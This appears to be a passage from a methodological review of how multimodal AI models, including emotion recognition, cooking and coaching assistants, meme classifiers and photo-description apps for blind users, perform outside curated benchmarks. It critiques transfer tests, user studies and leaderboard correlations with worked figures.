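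## Transfer tests on calls, wearable sensors, home kitchens and real memes

The retests on unseen speakers and new clips used data similar to what the models had trained on, whereas a transfer test uses data from a different source. Comparing the transferred model with one trained on the new source is more informative than measuring the drop in its score, as people often do, because the new data may be harder or easier than the old. If both models do badly, the new data are hard, but if only the transferred model does badly, much of what it learned does not carry over.

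### Emotion on emergency calls

In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) developed a speech-emotion model on the improvised part of IEMOCAP, then applied the same design to CEMO, a collection of real calls to a French medical emergency line. They used 2 hours 16 minutes of CEMO, made up of 440 dialogues with 485 callers. On both datasets, they kept the test speakers out of training and measured recall averaged over the emotions, so the model could not score well just by predicting "neutral" every time.

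When classifying speech into four emotions, where guessing would give 25%, the model scored 63.0% on IEMOCAP's actors and 45.6% on CEMO's calls. The team retrained the model for each dataset, so the 17-point gap reflects how much harder the calls were. It doesn't measure how badly a model trained on actors would do on calls.

Segments of the CEMO calls averaged 1.7 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the acted dialogues in IEMOCAP, and had telephone-quality sound. Both tests included anger and neutral, but IEMOCAP added sadness and happiness, while CEMO added fear and "positive", a category that covers interest, compassion, amusement and relief.

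When the team kept only anger and neutral, the model scored 81.1% on IEMOCAP and 76.9% on CEMO, which narrowed the gap to about 4 points. Guessing gives 50% on this easier task, but the gap still fell from 23 points to 8 when scores were rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. So the choice of emotions probably accounts for more of the original gap than the telephone line does.

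The team then ran a true transfer test with these two emotions. A model trained on IEMOCAP, without tuning on CEMO, scored 61.9% on the emergency calls. That is 15 points below the model trained on CEMO and less than half as far above guessing. The IEMOCAP model's 81.1% on its own dataset would therefore mislead a company buying it for emergency calls.

The test does not show how much of this loss comes from using actors. The language also changed from English to French, and Deschamps-Berger and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of language from that of the task. The CEMO model also learned from hundreds of callers, while the IEMOCAP model learned from at most ten actors. Each figure comes from the best run of an experiment, so typical results would be somewhat lower.

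CEMO is also a selected sample, which excludes the agents' speech and 322 callers who sounded neutral throughout. A system on the emergency line would process those callers too, and could raise a false alarm on any of them.

### Newer tests on voices and faces

Ismail (2025), in *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested transfer in the opposite direction, from IEMOCAP's mix of scripted and improvised dialogue to the more theatrical RAVDESS. Without tuning on RAVDESS, the model was 46.6% accurate on four emotions. Its accuracy on IEMOCAP was 75.5%, but that figure comes from a random split, so the model had trained on other recordings of the test speakers. Versions tested on unseen IEMOCAP speakers were about 60% accurate. About half of the apparent 29-point drop therefore comes from the random split.

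The errors were also very uneven across emotions. The model recognised 99% of the angry RAVDESS clips, 55% of the neutral ones and 27% of the sad ones. Average recall was 45.6%, which implies that it recognised only about 1% of the happy clips, and it labelled most of them angry. Ismail concludes that the model still detects arousal, meaning how activated a speaker sounds. That may be true, but a call centre using the model to detect angry customers would also get alerts about happy ones.

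Scores can also fall when neither dataset comes from a studio. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026), Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat trained three face-emotion models on each of three collections of web photographs, then tested each trained model on the other two. In all 18 transfers, accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points lower than for the same design trained on the target collection.

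One of these transfers shows why comparing a model's score on a new collection with its original score can mislead. The POSTER++ design, trained on the AffectNet collection, scored 67% on AffectNet and 75% on another collection, RAF-DB. Although its score rose, it was still 17 points below the 92% that POSTER++ scored on RAF-DB when trained on that collection.

Jamróz and colleagues think the main problem is that each team labelled its photographs by its own conventions. They note that ExpW, the third collection, has many faces labelled neutral, and that POSTER++ trained on it classified too many AffectNet faces as neutral. But a model could also learn to predict "neutral" too often because neutral faces are common in its training data, even if every label is right. The pictures also differed, and some ExpW faces were only 23 pixels wide. To isolate the effect of the labels, one group of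 annotators would have to relabel photographs from all three collections.

### Wearable sensors in daily life

The main evidence that models can transfer well from controlled recordings to daily life comes from body sensors. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) brought together 19 datasets of skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and pulse, measured by shining light into the skin. It reduced the labels to whether arousal was high and whether valence was positive.

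They then grouped the datasets by setting. Eleven came from laboratories, three came from semi-realistic tasks such as a simulated online job interview and exercise on a stationary bicycle, and one mixed laboratory and home recordings. The other four came from real life and covered nurses at work, students in lectures, and two groups of people going about their days. The table gives the best F1 for valence on the real-life datasets. Each row except the last shows what the models trained on.

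| Training data | Skin conductance | Pulse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-realistic tasks | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Laboratory | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| The other real-life datasets | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| A pretrained model with no further training | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Part of this pattern comes from selection, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear for training on semi-realistic tasks and avoiding real-life data. Singh and colleagues compared three simple models and several versions of a pretrained one. The first two rows show the score of whichever did best on the test data, while the third shows the better of only two models. The 0.88 is also the best of three sensor combinations, which averaged 0.78. For arousal, the same transfer gave between 0.59 and 0.73.

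Selection can't explain everything, though. The model that reached 0.88 was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A random forest was also one of the two candidates in the third row, where it scored no higher than 0.42.

The mix of labels may explain more. Dapper supplies 3,001 of the 4,282 real-life samples, and 90% of its samples have negative valence, compared with 70% across all four real-life datasets. On the pooled samples, a program that always answered "negative" would get an F1 of 0.83 if F1 were calculated for the negative class only, and 0.41 if it were averaged over both classes. So 0.88 could be excellent or only slightly better than a constant answer, depending on how F1 was calculated.

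Class balance could also explain why real-life training data seemed so poor. About two-thirds of the samples from the semi-realistic tasks are negative, and Dapper is also mostly negative. The other three real-life datasets are about 75% positive, so a model trained on them would predict positive too often when tested on Dapper. This explanation is tentative because Singh and colleagues added copies of rarer cases in their main benchmark, which would weaken the effect if they did the same here, and because their written descriptions of two of the datasets disagree with their table of label counts.

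"Valence" also means different things in different datasets, which is another reason for doubt. In part of the exercise data, cycling at up to 85 revolutions per minute counts as positive and faster cycling as negative. Dapper pairs people's reports of how they felt with sensor data from two hours before each report to 15 minutes after. It would be surprising if a body signal learned largely from exercise and interview stress predicted everyday mood this well, and a shared tilt towards negative labels seems a more likely explanation.

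The researchers also rescaled each person's measurements using that person's lowest and highest values. A device would not have these values on a new user's first day.

FEEL is therefore weak evidence that controlled recordings prepare a model for daily life, though it does show that transfer scores are not always low. Singh and colleagues could check whether the 0.88 reflects real skill by reporting recall for each class on each real-life dataset.

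### From cooking videos to home kitchens

EgoYC2, the set of YouCook2 recipes filmed in home kitchens, offers a cleaner comparison because Ohkawa and colleagues gave each new video the same captions as the web video it was based on. They used 151 home videos for training and 75 for testing, and kept the web versions of the 75 test recipes out of the training data.

The model had to find the steps in each video and caption each one. Ohkawa and colleagues scored the captions with CIDEr, which gives higher scores to captions whose wording is closer to the reference captions and puts more weight on distinctive phrases.

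| Training data | Input from the home videos | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Web videos only | Full picture | 3.6 |
| Home videos only | Full picture | 12.3 |
| Web videos, then both | Full picture | 38.1 |
| Home videos only | Hands and held objects picked out | 29.6 |
| Web videos, then both | Hands and held objects picked out | 52.5 |
| Web videos, then both, with training to ignore viewpoint | Hands and held objects picked out | 59.0 |

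The model trained only on web videos from YouCook2 was almost useless in home kitchens, scoring 3.6. But adding the web videos to the home videos in training roughly tripled the score, from 12.3 to 38.1. A developer who saw only the 3.6 might wrongly conclude that YouCook2 would not help train a home assistant.

Software tracked the cook's hands, cropped the picture around them and marked the objects they were holding or acting on. This raised the score from 38.1 to 52.5 with the same training videos. Focusing on the hands helped because a worn camera moves with the cook's head.

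The last gain came from training the model to ignore viewpoint. Ohkawa and colleagues divided the web footage into shots with a face and shots without one. Those without a face are mostly close-ups of hands, which look more like the view from a worn camera. A small classifier was trained to predict the viewpoint from the model's internal description of each frame, while the model was trained to prevent this. The training used the two kinds of web shot first, then added the home footage. A standard version of the method, without the intermediate step, scored 53.1.

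The 3.6 may overstate how much the change of kitchen and camera hurt performance. The model takes numerical summaries of the frames as input, and the paper's appendix indicates that different networks produced the summaries for the web and home videos. If so, the web-only model received input in an unfamiliar format, which the adapted models had a chance to learn. Repeating the test with one network for both sets of videos would show whether this affected the result.

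The steps also last much longer in the home videos. The web-only model's predicted time segments overlapped with the true ones by 18%, compared with 50% after adaptation, so its captioning score was poor partly because it captioned the wrong parts of the videos.

Adapting the model required 151 training videos, or roughly 29 hours of labelled home cooking. Even the adapted model would probably do worse on videos of cooks who were less well prepared than these participants.

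### Guiding someone during a task

Helping someone while they cook is harder than describing a finished video. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models that accept video can coach people live. It used 2,458 videos of people cooking, exercising and handling equipment, drawn from four existing datasets already annotated with actions and mistakes.

At each tested moment, a model received the last 60 seconds of video and the conversation so far. It could give an instruction, confirm that a step was complete, point out a mistake or stay silent. Twelve models were tested without any training on this data.

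Liu and colleagues compared each response with a reference response, using a version of F1 that gives partial credit for similar meaning and timing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 42.0 for instructions, 33.8 for error reports and 34.3 for corrections. Doubao-Seed-1.8 scored 49.6, 41.9 and 42.7 respectively. An ordinary instruction can earn partial credit for mentioning the right ingredient, so Gemini's score of 33.8 does not mean that it noticed a third of the errors. When an AI judge rated the content of Gemini's responses, the gap was wider, with 33.0 for instructions and 20.2 for errors.

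Timing was an even more basic problem. Liu and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Pro missed 22% of the interventions it should have made, but in their table 22% is a share of all tested moments, including those when the model should have stayed silent. The next table shows the figures recalculated separately for each kind of moment.

| Model | Stayed silent when it should have spoken | Spoke when it should have stayed silent |
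|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% | 88% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on GuideMe | 37% | 56% |

No model did well on both. Training on GuideMe mainly made Qwen3-VL-8B speak less often, so it interrupted less but missed more. Models also sometimes spoke at the right moment but said the wrong thing. In one video of someone making a pizza in a mug, the reference response is a warning about the measuring spoon, but most of the models that spoke moved on to the next ingredient.

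The test was easier than real use in two respects. First, the models received the correct conversation history, including earlier corrections they might have missed. In a sample of 100 videos, the share of interventions that Gemini 3 Pro missed rose from 37% to 63% when it had to rely on its own earlier responses. Second, the main test used roughly equal numbers of moments for speaking and for silence, whereas a real coach should be silent most of the time. When the researchers queried Gemini 3 Pro every second, it spoke at about half of the moments that called for silence.

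The test may also be unfair to the models because a language model wrote the reference conversations from the annotations, and some of its remarks are odd. The warning about the spoon is to make sure it is clean and dry. A later remark is to use marinara, not salsa, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's response was just to add marinara, which is useful advice. The next instruction is fairly predictable from the recipe, but the wording of an invented warning is not, so some of the gap between instructions and error reports may come from the references. People could check this by judging a sample of responses without seeing the reference text.

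GuideMe has no matching score on curated video, so it can't measure how much accuracy these models lose in practical settings. It does show that a model's ability to describe a procedure is poor evidence that the model can coach someone through it. The newest models in the study, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, came out in early 2026, and later ones may do better.

### Memes from Pinterest

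In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took models trained on the Hateful Memes Challenge and tested them on memes from Pinterest, without tuning them on any Pinterest data. They first repeated the original test, but replaced the exact words of each meme with text that the program Tesseract had read from the image. They then tested the models on the Pinterest memes, also using machine-read text. Each set had 540 memes, 37% of them labelled hateful.

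| Model | Input | Challenge memes, exact text | Challenge memes, machine-read text | Pinterest memes, machine-read text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion | Both | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT | Both | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid | Both | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT | Text | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid | Image | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP, no task training | Image | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
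| CLIP with a linear probe | Image | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The scores are F1 for the hateful class. Machine-read text alone lowered the scores of the four models that use text by 0.03 to 0.09. The memes and labels stayed the same, so reading errors must have caused the drop. Better text-recognition software might reduce it. On 100 hand-checked Pinterest memes, EasyOCR's output was closer to the true wording than Tesseract's.

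On Pinterest memes, Late Fusion and Concat BERT each lost about another 0.09, but the other models gained, including MMBT-Grid, which also combines text and image. Kirk and colleagues say all three multimodal models did worse on Pinterest than on Challenge memes with machine-read text, but their table contradicts this for MMBT-Grid.

CLIP, which had learned from about 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, scored highest throughout. The linear probe is a simple classifier that the researchers trained on CLIP's description of each Challenge image. It held steady on Pinterest, but its level was low. A program that called every meme hateful would find all the hateful ones with a precision of 0.37, which gives

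$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.37 \times 1}{0.37 + 1} \approx 0.54$$

The CLIP probe barely beat this, and Late Fusion fell short of it even on the Challenge memes with exact text. A model can have some skill and still score below 0.54, because F1 penalises a model that rarely answers "hateful". But a score just above that of a constant answer is weak evidence that the skill transferred. AUROC, which the Challenge also uses, would be fairer because it doesn't depend on how readily a model answers "hateful".

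The Pinterest labels make both the losses and the gains hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues labelled the memes by search term and did not judge them individually. A meme was labelled hateful if it came up in a search for something like "sexist memes" or a slur, and harmless if it came up for words such as "wholesome", "food" or "maths". Pinterest users may call a joke offensive when it would not count as hate speech under the Challenge's definition. A model that correctly classified such a joke as not hateful would be marked wrong.

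The same labels can also make the test easier, because a model may be able to tell maths memes from sexist ones by their subject without recognising hate. Consistent with this, a simple word-counting classifier trained separately on each dataset was 68.2% accurate on Pinterest and 60.7% on the Challenge memes. These differences in subject may be why the image-only models gained.

The memes were also more varied. The team estimated that about 15% of the Pinterest images were just text and 7% were screenshots, two types that the Challenge leaves out. Scoring each type separately, with labels from trained annotators, would show whether these images caused the losses.

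### Changed inputs, changed labels and broad pretraining

The meme test with machine-read text is the clearest case of a performance loss from changed inputs, because nothing else changed. EgoYC2 probably shows the same kind of loss, since its captions stayed the same and much of the loss disappeared when the model received a steadier view of the hands. But the team processed the web and home videos differently, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

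The evidence about labels is less direct. The emergency calls became much easier when only the shared emotions remained, which suggests that the categories mattered. Different labelling habits are a plausible cause of the losses in the face tests. On Pinterest and in FEEL, changed labels may even have raised some scores, so good transfer between datasets with different labels should be checked as carefully as bad transfer. GuideMe's models faced a different problem because they had to decide when to speak as well as what to say.

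Broad pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, varied collection before being trained for the task, can make it much less sensitive to changed inputs. The best evidence comes from *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, in which Apple researchers trained the same type of emotion classifier on different descriptions of the sound. One was a conventional set of pitch and frequency measurements, and the others came from large pretrained speech models. All the classifiers learned from the same training portion of a 238-hour podcast dataset, and the researchers did not tune them on the two new datasets, CMU-MOSEI and five hours of conversation from 85 speakers.

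| Description of the sound | Podcasts | CMU-MOSEI | New conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch and frequency measurements | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| HuBERT | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| WavLM | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Whisper | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The figures are recall averaged over emotions. The conventional measurements were about 10 points behind the pretrained models on podcasts but about 30 points behind on the new conversations. The researchers describe the conversations as an easier test than the podcasts, so the pretrained models may have transferred slightly less well than their steady scores suggest. The difference in difficulty would not explain why only the conventional measurements failed.

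The same researchers also added noise to podcast recordings without changing the labels. When they raised the noise from a moderate to a high level, agreement with human ratings of valence fell from 0.26 to 0.14 for the conventional measurements, but only from 0.71 to 0.69 for Whisper.

Pretraining does not guarantee this stability. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the output of eight pretrained models and tested them across five acted datasets, without tuning them on the target dataset. With five emotions to choose from, guessing would give about 20%. Trained and tested on CREMA-D, the classifiers based on WavLM and Whisper were almost equally accurate, at 71.4% and 71.1%. On RAVDESS, the same two scored 32.3% and 64.6%, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the CREMA-D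 scores. TRILLsson, a model pretrained to capture how people speak rather than what they say, did best on both datasets, with 79.7% and 72.4%.

These results are also relevant to the emergency calls, where the language changed along with everything else. Phukan and colleagues trained a TRILLsson classifier on RAVDESS, which is in English. It scored 17 points lower on CREMA-D, also in English, than a classifier trained on CREMA-D, and 19 points lower on the German dataset Emo-DB than one trained on Emo-DB. A change of language therefore need not add much to the loss, at least when both datasets contain acted speech.

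WavLM performed consistently in Apple's tests but did badly in this one, probably because the two teams used it differently. The Apple researchers used a larger version, chose the internal layer most closely related to emotion, and trained on part of a dataset with more than 1,800 speakers. Phukan and colleagues used a smaller version, took only its last layer, and trained on the 91 actors in CREMA-D.

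Averages can stay steady even when results differ widely between speakers. In Apple's new conversations, average recall was above 0.75 for about 14% of the men but only 7% of the women.

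## Observations of real users, and whether benchmark rankings hold

Transfer tests still use recordings collected and labelled in advance. When researchers watch people use a system, they also see requests that no test contains, and sometimes learn whether people got what they wanted. Most published evidence comes from studies of assistants for household tasks, apps that describe photographs to blind people, and chatbots that accept images or speech.

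### What people ask a task assistant

TWIZ-v2 guided Amazon Alexa users through recipes and do-it-yourself tasks with speech, text, pictures and video. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analyses 30,000 conversations from a 12-month period when the assistant was open to any Alexa user in the United States. Nearly every conversation was with a different person, and 91% were on devices with a screen. The assistant was built for a competition in 2023, so the logs provide little evidence of how well current models would do.

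Only 56% of users chose a task. Those who started one completed half of its steps on average, and more than two-thirds of all turns were greetings, searches and task overviews. Ferreira and colleagues think many people were just exploring. Others may have stopped because they already knew the remaining steps. The logs do not record how the meals turned out.

These conversations differed greatly from those in Wizard of Tasks, a dataset of crowdworkers' dialogues about similar tasks. Alexa users' requests averaged 2.9 words, compared with 12.8 in the dataset. Complex requests, such as questions about a step or about ingredient substitutions, made up 8.8% of real interactions and 47.5% of the crowdsourced ones. About 17% of real interactions were unclear, off-topic or about sensitive subjects, but such interactions were very rare in the dataset. A developer who tested only on Wizard of Tasks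 would therefore learn much more about how a system answers detailed questions than about how it recovers from a misheard command.

Some of this difference comes from the product's design. Users tapped the screen in 65% of turns, and people who can tap a button for the next step have less reason to talk.

Ferreira and colleagues also filtered the logs, dropping conversations with fewer than three turns and those in which more than 10% of turns had nothing to do with the assistant's functions. People who gave up at once are therefore missing, and the true share of off-topic requests is probably higher than in the filtered logs.

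### Smart glasses in the kitchen

In *Pro²Assist*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested one system on both curated data and new recordings of people wearing smart glasses. The system tracks the wearer's head and hand movements, compares the video with a written guide to the task, and decides whether to display advice. The curated data consisted of 1,089 moments from public first-person videos of ten tasks, such as making tea or assembling a computer. For the new recordings, 20 participants each performed an assigned task in the glasses and then labelled their own recording.

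Three measures match across the curated test and a part of the glasses test that covered three tasks the system had not trained on.

| Measure | Curated test | Glasses, three unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the current step | 93.6% | 82.2% |
| Identified how far along the step was | 77.2% | 71.0% |
| Correctly decided whether to offer help | 86.9% | 75.3% |

The drops of 6 to 12 points do not isolate the effect of real use, because the tasks, people and cameras all changed at once. Leakage may also have raised the curated scores. Xu and colleagues split the moments at random, which probably put moments from the same video in both the training and test sets.

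The curated test also supplied a record of the steps already completed with each sample, whereas the live system has to build that record from its own predictions. In the glasses test, Xu and colleagues removed a component that waits for several consistent predictions before marking a step as complete, and step accuracy fell by more than 20% because single mistakes built up. GuideMe's models had similar trouble when they had to rely on their own earlier responses.

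In a questionnaire, 18 of the 20 participants called the assistant useful. One complained that it announced the end of a step while they were still scooping peanut butter. The study did not measure whether people made better food with the glasses than without them, so these answers reflect only participants' impressions.

*Vid2Coach* (Huh, Ashutosh and colleagues, 2025) did measure people's work. The system turns a how-to video into spoken steps, describes what each finished step should look like, and monitors the cook through smart glasses. Eight blind or low-vision people, all with cooking experience, each made two unfamiliar dishes in their own kitchens, one with Vid2Coach and the other with the original video, its transcript and whatever apps or human helpers they normally used.

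Five people finished the dish with Vid2Coach and one finished with the usual tools. Participants averaged 4.4 mistakes with the system and 11.0 without it. This is good evidence that the system helped, though the group was small and the researchers chose the recipes, brought the ingredients and stayed in the room.

Several failures involved things that a test on separate video frames would probably omit. The system judged a pancake by its pale top when the underside was already brown. When some bacon slices were done and others were raw, it told the cook to continue, and the finished slices burned. Sizzling and fan noise drowned out commands, and the system once heard "It's fun" as "It's done" and moved to the next step. It also missed an eggshell on the closed lid of a bin because it looked only for mistakes in the recipe.

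People also compensated for the system's weaknesses. While asking about a salt bottle, one participant turned it so that her hand would not cover the label. Another, trying to find dropped bacon, repeated a question while looking at different parts of the stove. Tests on fixed recordings give the system no such help, so they can underestimate what a person and a system manage together.

Huh and colleagues separately checked how well the system judged progress from single frames. For quick actions, such as adding flour, it was right 53% of the time on narrow-angle footage from the glasses and 73% on wide-angle footage from a better camera. For repeated actions, the figures were 60% and 80%. Each percentage is based on about 15 frames, so each difference is only three frames. The two cameras also filmed different cooking sessions.

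### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people photograph things to find out what they are, and they cannot easily check the picture first. VizWiz, an early app for this purpose, sent users' photographs and questions to sighted helpers, and researchers have since built several datasets from its pictures. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested models' captions for 1,859 of these photographs, each showing one household product. A caption counted as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right and contained no serious error.

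| Model | No flaws (729 photos) | At least one flaw (1,130) | Blurred, badly framed and rotated (132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 27.3% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 15.9% |

On clean photographs alone, Llama and Molmo would have seemed equally good, since Molmo led by only five pictures out of 729. On flawed photographs, Llama led by 90 out of 1,130. Molmo had particular difficulty with rotation, identifying 35% of products when that was the only flaw, compared with 71% for Llama. The order of GPT-4.1 and Gemini stayed the same overall.

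The clean and flawed photographs show different products, so some of the drop may come from harder products. But people could identify every product, because Garg and colleagues removed any picture whose contents they could not verify. They also left out photographs that most crowdworkers found unrecognisable and those with more than one product. A live app receives both kinds, though its users can take another photograph or ask a further question.

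Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind or low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024 as they used an app based on GPT-4o for their own purposes. These included sorting boxes before a move, checking whether a sausage was cooked and finding an airport pick-up point. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then took questions. The researchers checked its answers against the 551 submissions.

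About 92% of the first descriptions contained nothing false. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, the model answered 57% correctly and another 6% correctly but incompletely. It gave some false information in response to 22% and declined to answer 11%. The rest were technical failures or replies that ignored the question.

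Users asked about text most often, and 35% of the answers to those questions contained errors, including wrong cooking times and medicine doses. A developer who tested only the opening descriptions would have missed most of these errors. The 22% figure also excludes 77 questions that could not be answered from the photographs. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that the model often replied confidently when text was unreadable.

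In an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions were rated fully accurate. The two studies scored accuracy differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is too large for the scoring difference alone to explain. Models newer than GPT-4o would presumably do better still.

Participants chose their own tasks, but this was still not quite ordinary use. They all already knew apps of this kind, and a beginner might take worse photographs or trust the answers more. The researchers also encouraged participants to submit at least one entry a day and told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone.

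### Satisfied users and wrong answers

Participants in the diary study rated their satisfaction with the app at 4.13 out of 5 on average, despite the errors. One reason is that people can mark down only the mistakes they notice. The app told one participant that a cheese had no blue mould on it. A friend who was there could see the mould, and the participant rated the answer low for trust. Without the friend, the participant might have rated the same answer highly.

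Users' ratings of TWIZ-v2 also poorly predicted how outsiders judged its conversations. Three annotators read 100 rated conversations and scored each from the user's point of view. With scores reduced to positive or negative, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time and with the users 61% of the time. Ferreira and colleagues had picked 20 conversations at each rating from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as positive, so calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time.

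They attribute the disagreement to stricter annotators, who gave an average score of 2.7, compared with the users' 3.4. But user ratings average 3.0 in a sample with equal numbers at each rating, so strictness explains less of the disagreement than those figures suggest. Only about one in six users left a rating.

Large chatbot comparisons use votes instead of ratings. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) contains 230,000 conversations about images from Chatbot Arena, a free website where people can put the same question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Users' requests included help with homework, code, diagrams and jokes. The logs come from 2024 and contain few medical questions or requests for visual assistance. The team also removed pictures with faces or identifying details, so the collection is still curated even though it comes from real use. In the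 diary study, about one entry in six contained sensitive material of this sort.

To turn votes into scores, Chou and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\beta$. They also fit a version that allows for style:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two answers in some feature of style, such as length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly that feature affects the vote. For length, $\gamma$ was 0.46 when people asked for a description of an image and 0.19 for homework. Both figures are positive, so longer answers tended to win, all else being equal. InternVL2, which wrote unusually long answers, fell in most categories of the ranking after the adjustment.

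The votes are a fairly consistent record of users' preferences. On 100 comparisons, users and expert annotators picked the same winner 72% of the time when ties were left out, and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. But the votes measure preference and not factual accuracy, as Chou and colleagues state, so if two models misread a medicine label, a vote shows only which wrong answer people liked more.

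### Whether a higher benchmark score predicts preference

The most direct test for speech comes from Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*. They paid 484 people to speak to six systems and choose between pairs of written replies, which produced 7,500 votes. They then compared the resulting ranking with the systems' scores on 20 existing speech datasets, including IEMOCAP and MELD. To measure agreement they used Kendall's rank correlation,

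$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. No dataset had a $\tau$ above 0.33. Six systems form 15 pairs, so even the best dataset ordered about ten pairs as the users did and five the other way round. All the datasets together explained 30% of the variation in preferences.

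GPT-4o did best on the datasets, but users preferred a simpler system in which Whisper transcribed the question and the language model Llama 3 answered it. This system discards the speaker's tone of voice, but the loss mattered little because half of a sample of 100 questions were factual, such as what a galaxy is, and few of the rest depended on how the person sounded. When people explained their votes, they most often mentioned how detailed the reply was (31% of explanations). They mentioned accuracy in 11% of explanations.

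The result means that skill at recognising emotion mattered little to these users, not that the emotion datasets fail to measure it. The users had all used chatbots before, and they might have voted differently if they had been upset customers.

Six systems are too few to settle how strong the relationship is. Two random orderings of six would reach a $\tau$ of 0.33 or more about 23% of the time, and a moderate real correlation could easily go undetected. The same caution applies to the two datasets that Li and colleagues single out as useful predictors. One tests spoken question answering, which is a plausible predictor of preference. The other tests how well models guess the speaker's age, and every model did worse than chance on it, so its link with preference may well be a coincidence.

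For images, Chou and colleagues found much closer agreement. They chose 500 questions from their logs and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of the same fixed model. Across 16 models, the resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the votes on Chatbot Arena. WildVision-Bench, an earlier test that also uses a model as the judge, reached 0.80. So a benchmark can predict preference very well when its questions come from the same website as the votes. Neither figure measures how well the ranking would hold for blind users or home cooks.

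Correlations like these also depend on how much the models differ in ability. The 16 ranged from small open models to the best commercial ones of 2024, and it is easier to rank a weak model below a strong one than to order two strong ones. In the older ImageNet study by Fang and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy seemed to predict results on the practical datasets across all the models, but among models above 70% on ImageNet the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.44.

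Their dataset of eye photographs also shows that developers can gain from larger images and from more, and more varied, training data. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the same design, scored 0.890 with similar changes. A customer choosing between several good models may therefore learn more from a small test on their own material than from leaderboard rankings. Rankings can also change with the test clips, as they did in audio-visual speech recognition.

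### Where field data are missing

No public study appears to have ranked several multimodal systems by benchmark score and then measured how well people completed their own tasks with each one. The Alexa logs cover a single assistant and record people's own tasks but not the results. Votes compare many models, but voters may not know which answer is right. The diary study checked the answers to people's own questions, but for only one model.

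The gap in evidence is wider for emotion recognition on customer calls and for moderation of social-media posts. The companies that run these systems could compare the systems' alarms with what staff later found, but no such comparison seems to be public for any system with known benchmark scores. Wearable assistants have been tried mainly on assigned tasks, over minutes or hours, with researchers present.

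The diary method could help show whether benchmark rankings hold in daily use. If the app sent each photograph to one of several models at random, researchers could check the answers as before and compare the resulting ranking with a benchmark's. Twenty people's entries would probably be too few to separate models of similar quality, but they might be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Llama and Molmo on flawed photographs.

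## How much of a multimodal score text alone can earn

A correct answer from a multimodal system does not show which inputs the answer came from. The simplest check is a text-only baseline, the score a model gets when it receives only the text of a multimodal test. On the sarcasm dataset MMSD, for example, one team's text-only RoBERTa beat every system that also received the image.

Researchers can get this baseline by training a separate model on the text, as that team did, or by withholding sound or pictures from a finished multimodal model. A separate model shows how well a system can score from text alone, but not how a multimodal system works. Withholding inputs tests the multimodal system itself, but the missing input may cause errors, and some models may refuse to answer questions about a missing picture.

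### A ten-question test

Suppose a test has ten questions about ten pictures, with four answer options each. A model gets eight right with the pictures and seven without them. A score of seven or eight on this test is therefore poor evidence of visual skill, because a system can score seven without the pictures.

Despite this result, the model may have used the pictures when it had them. Asked for the colour of a banana, it may answer "yellow" because it sees the banana in the picture, and give the same answer without the picture because most bananas are yellow.

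The totals can also hide changes in individual answers. The model might get questions 1 to 7 right without the pictures, and questions 1 to 5 and 8 to 10 right with them. The pictures would have changed at least five of its ten answers, three for the better and two for the worse, but raised the score by only one point.

Some of the seven correct answers may be lucky guesses. If the model knows $k$ answers and guesses the other $10-k$ at random, its expected score is

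$$k + \frac{10-k}{4}$$

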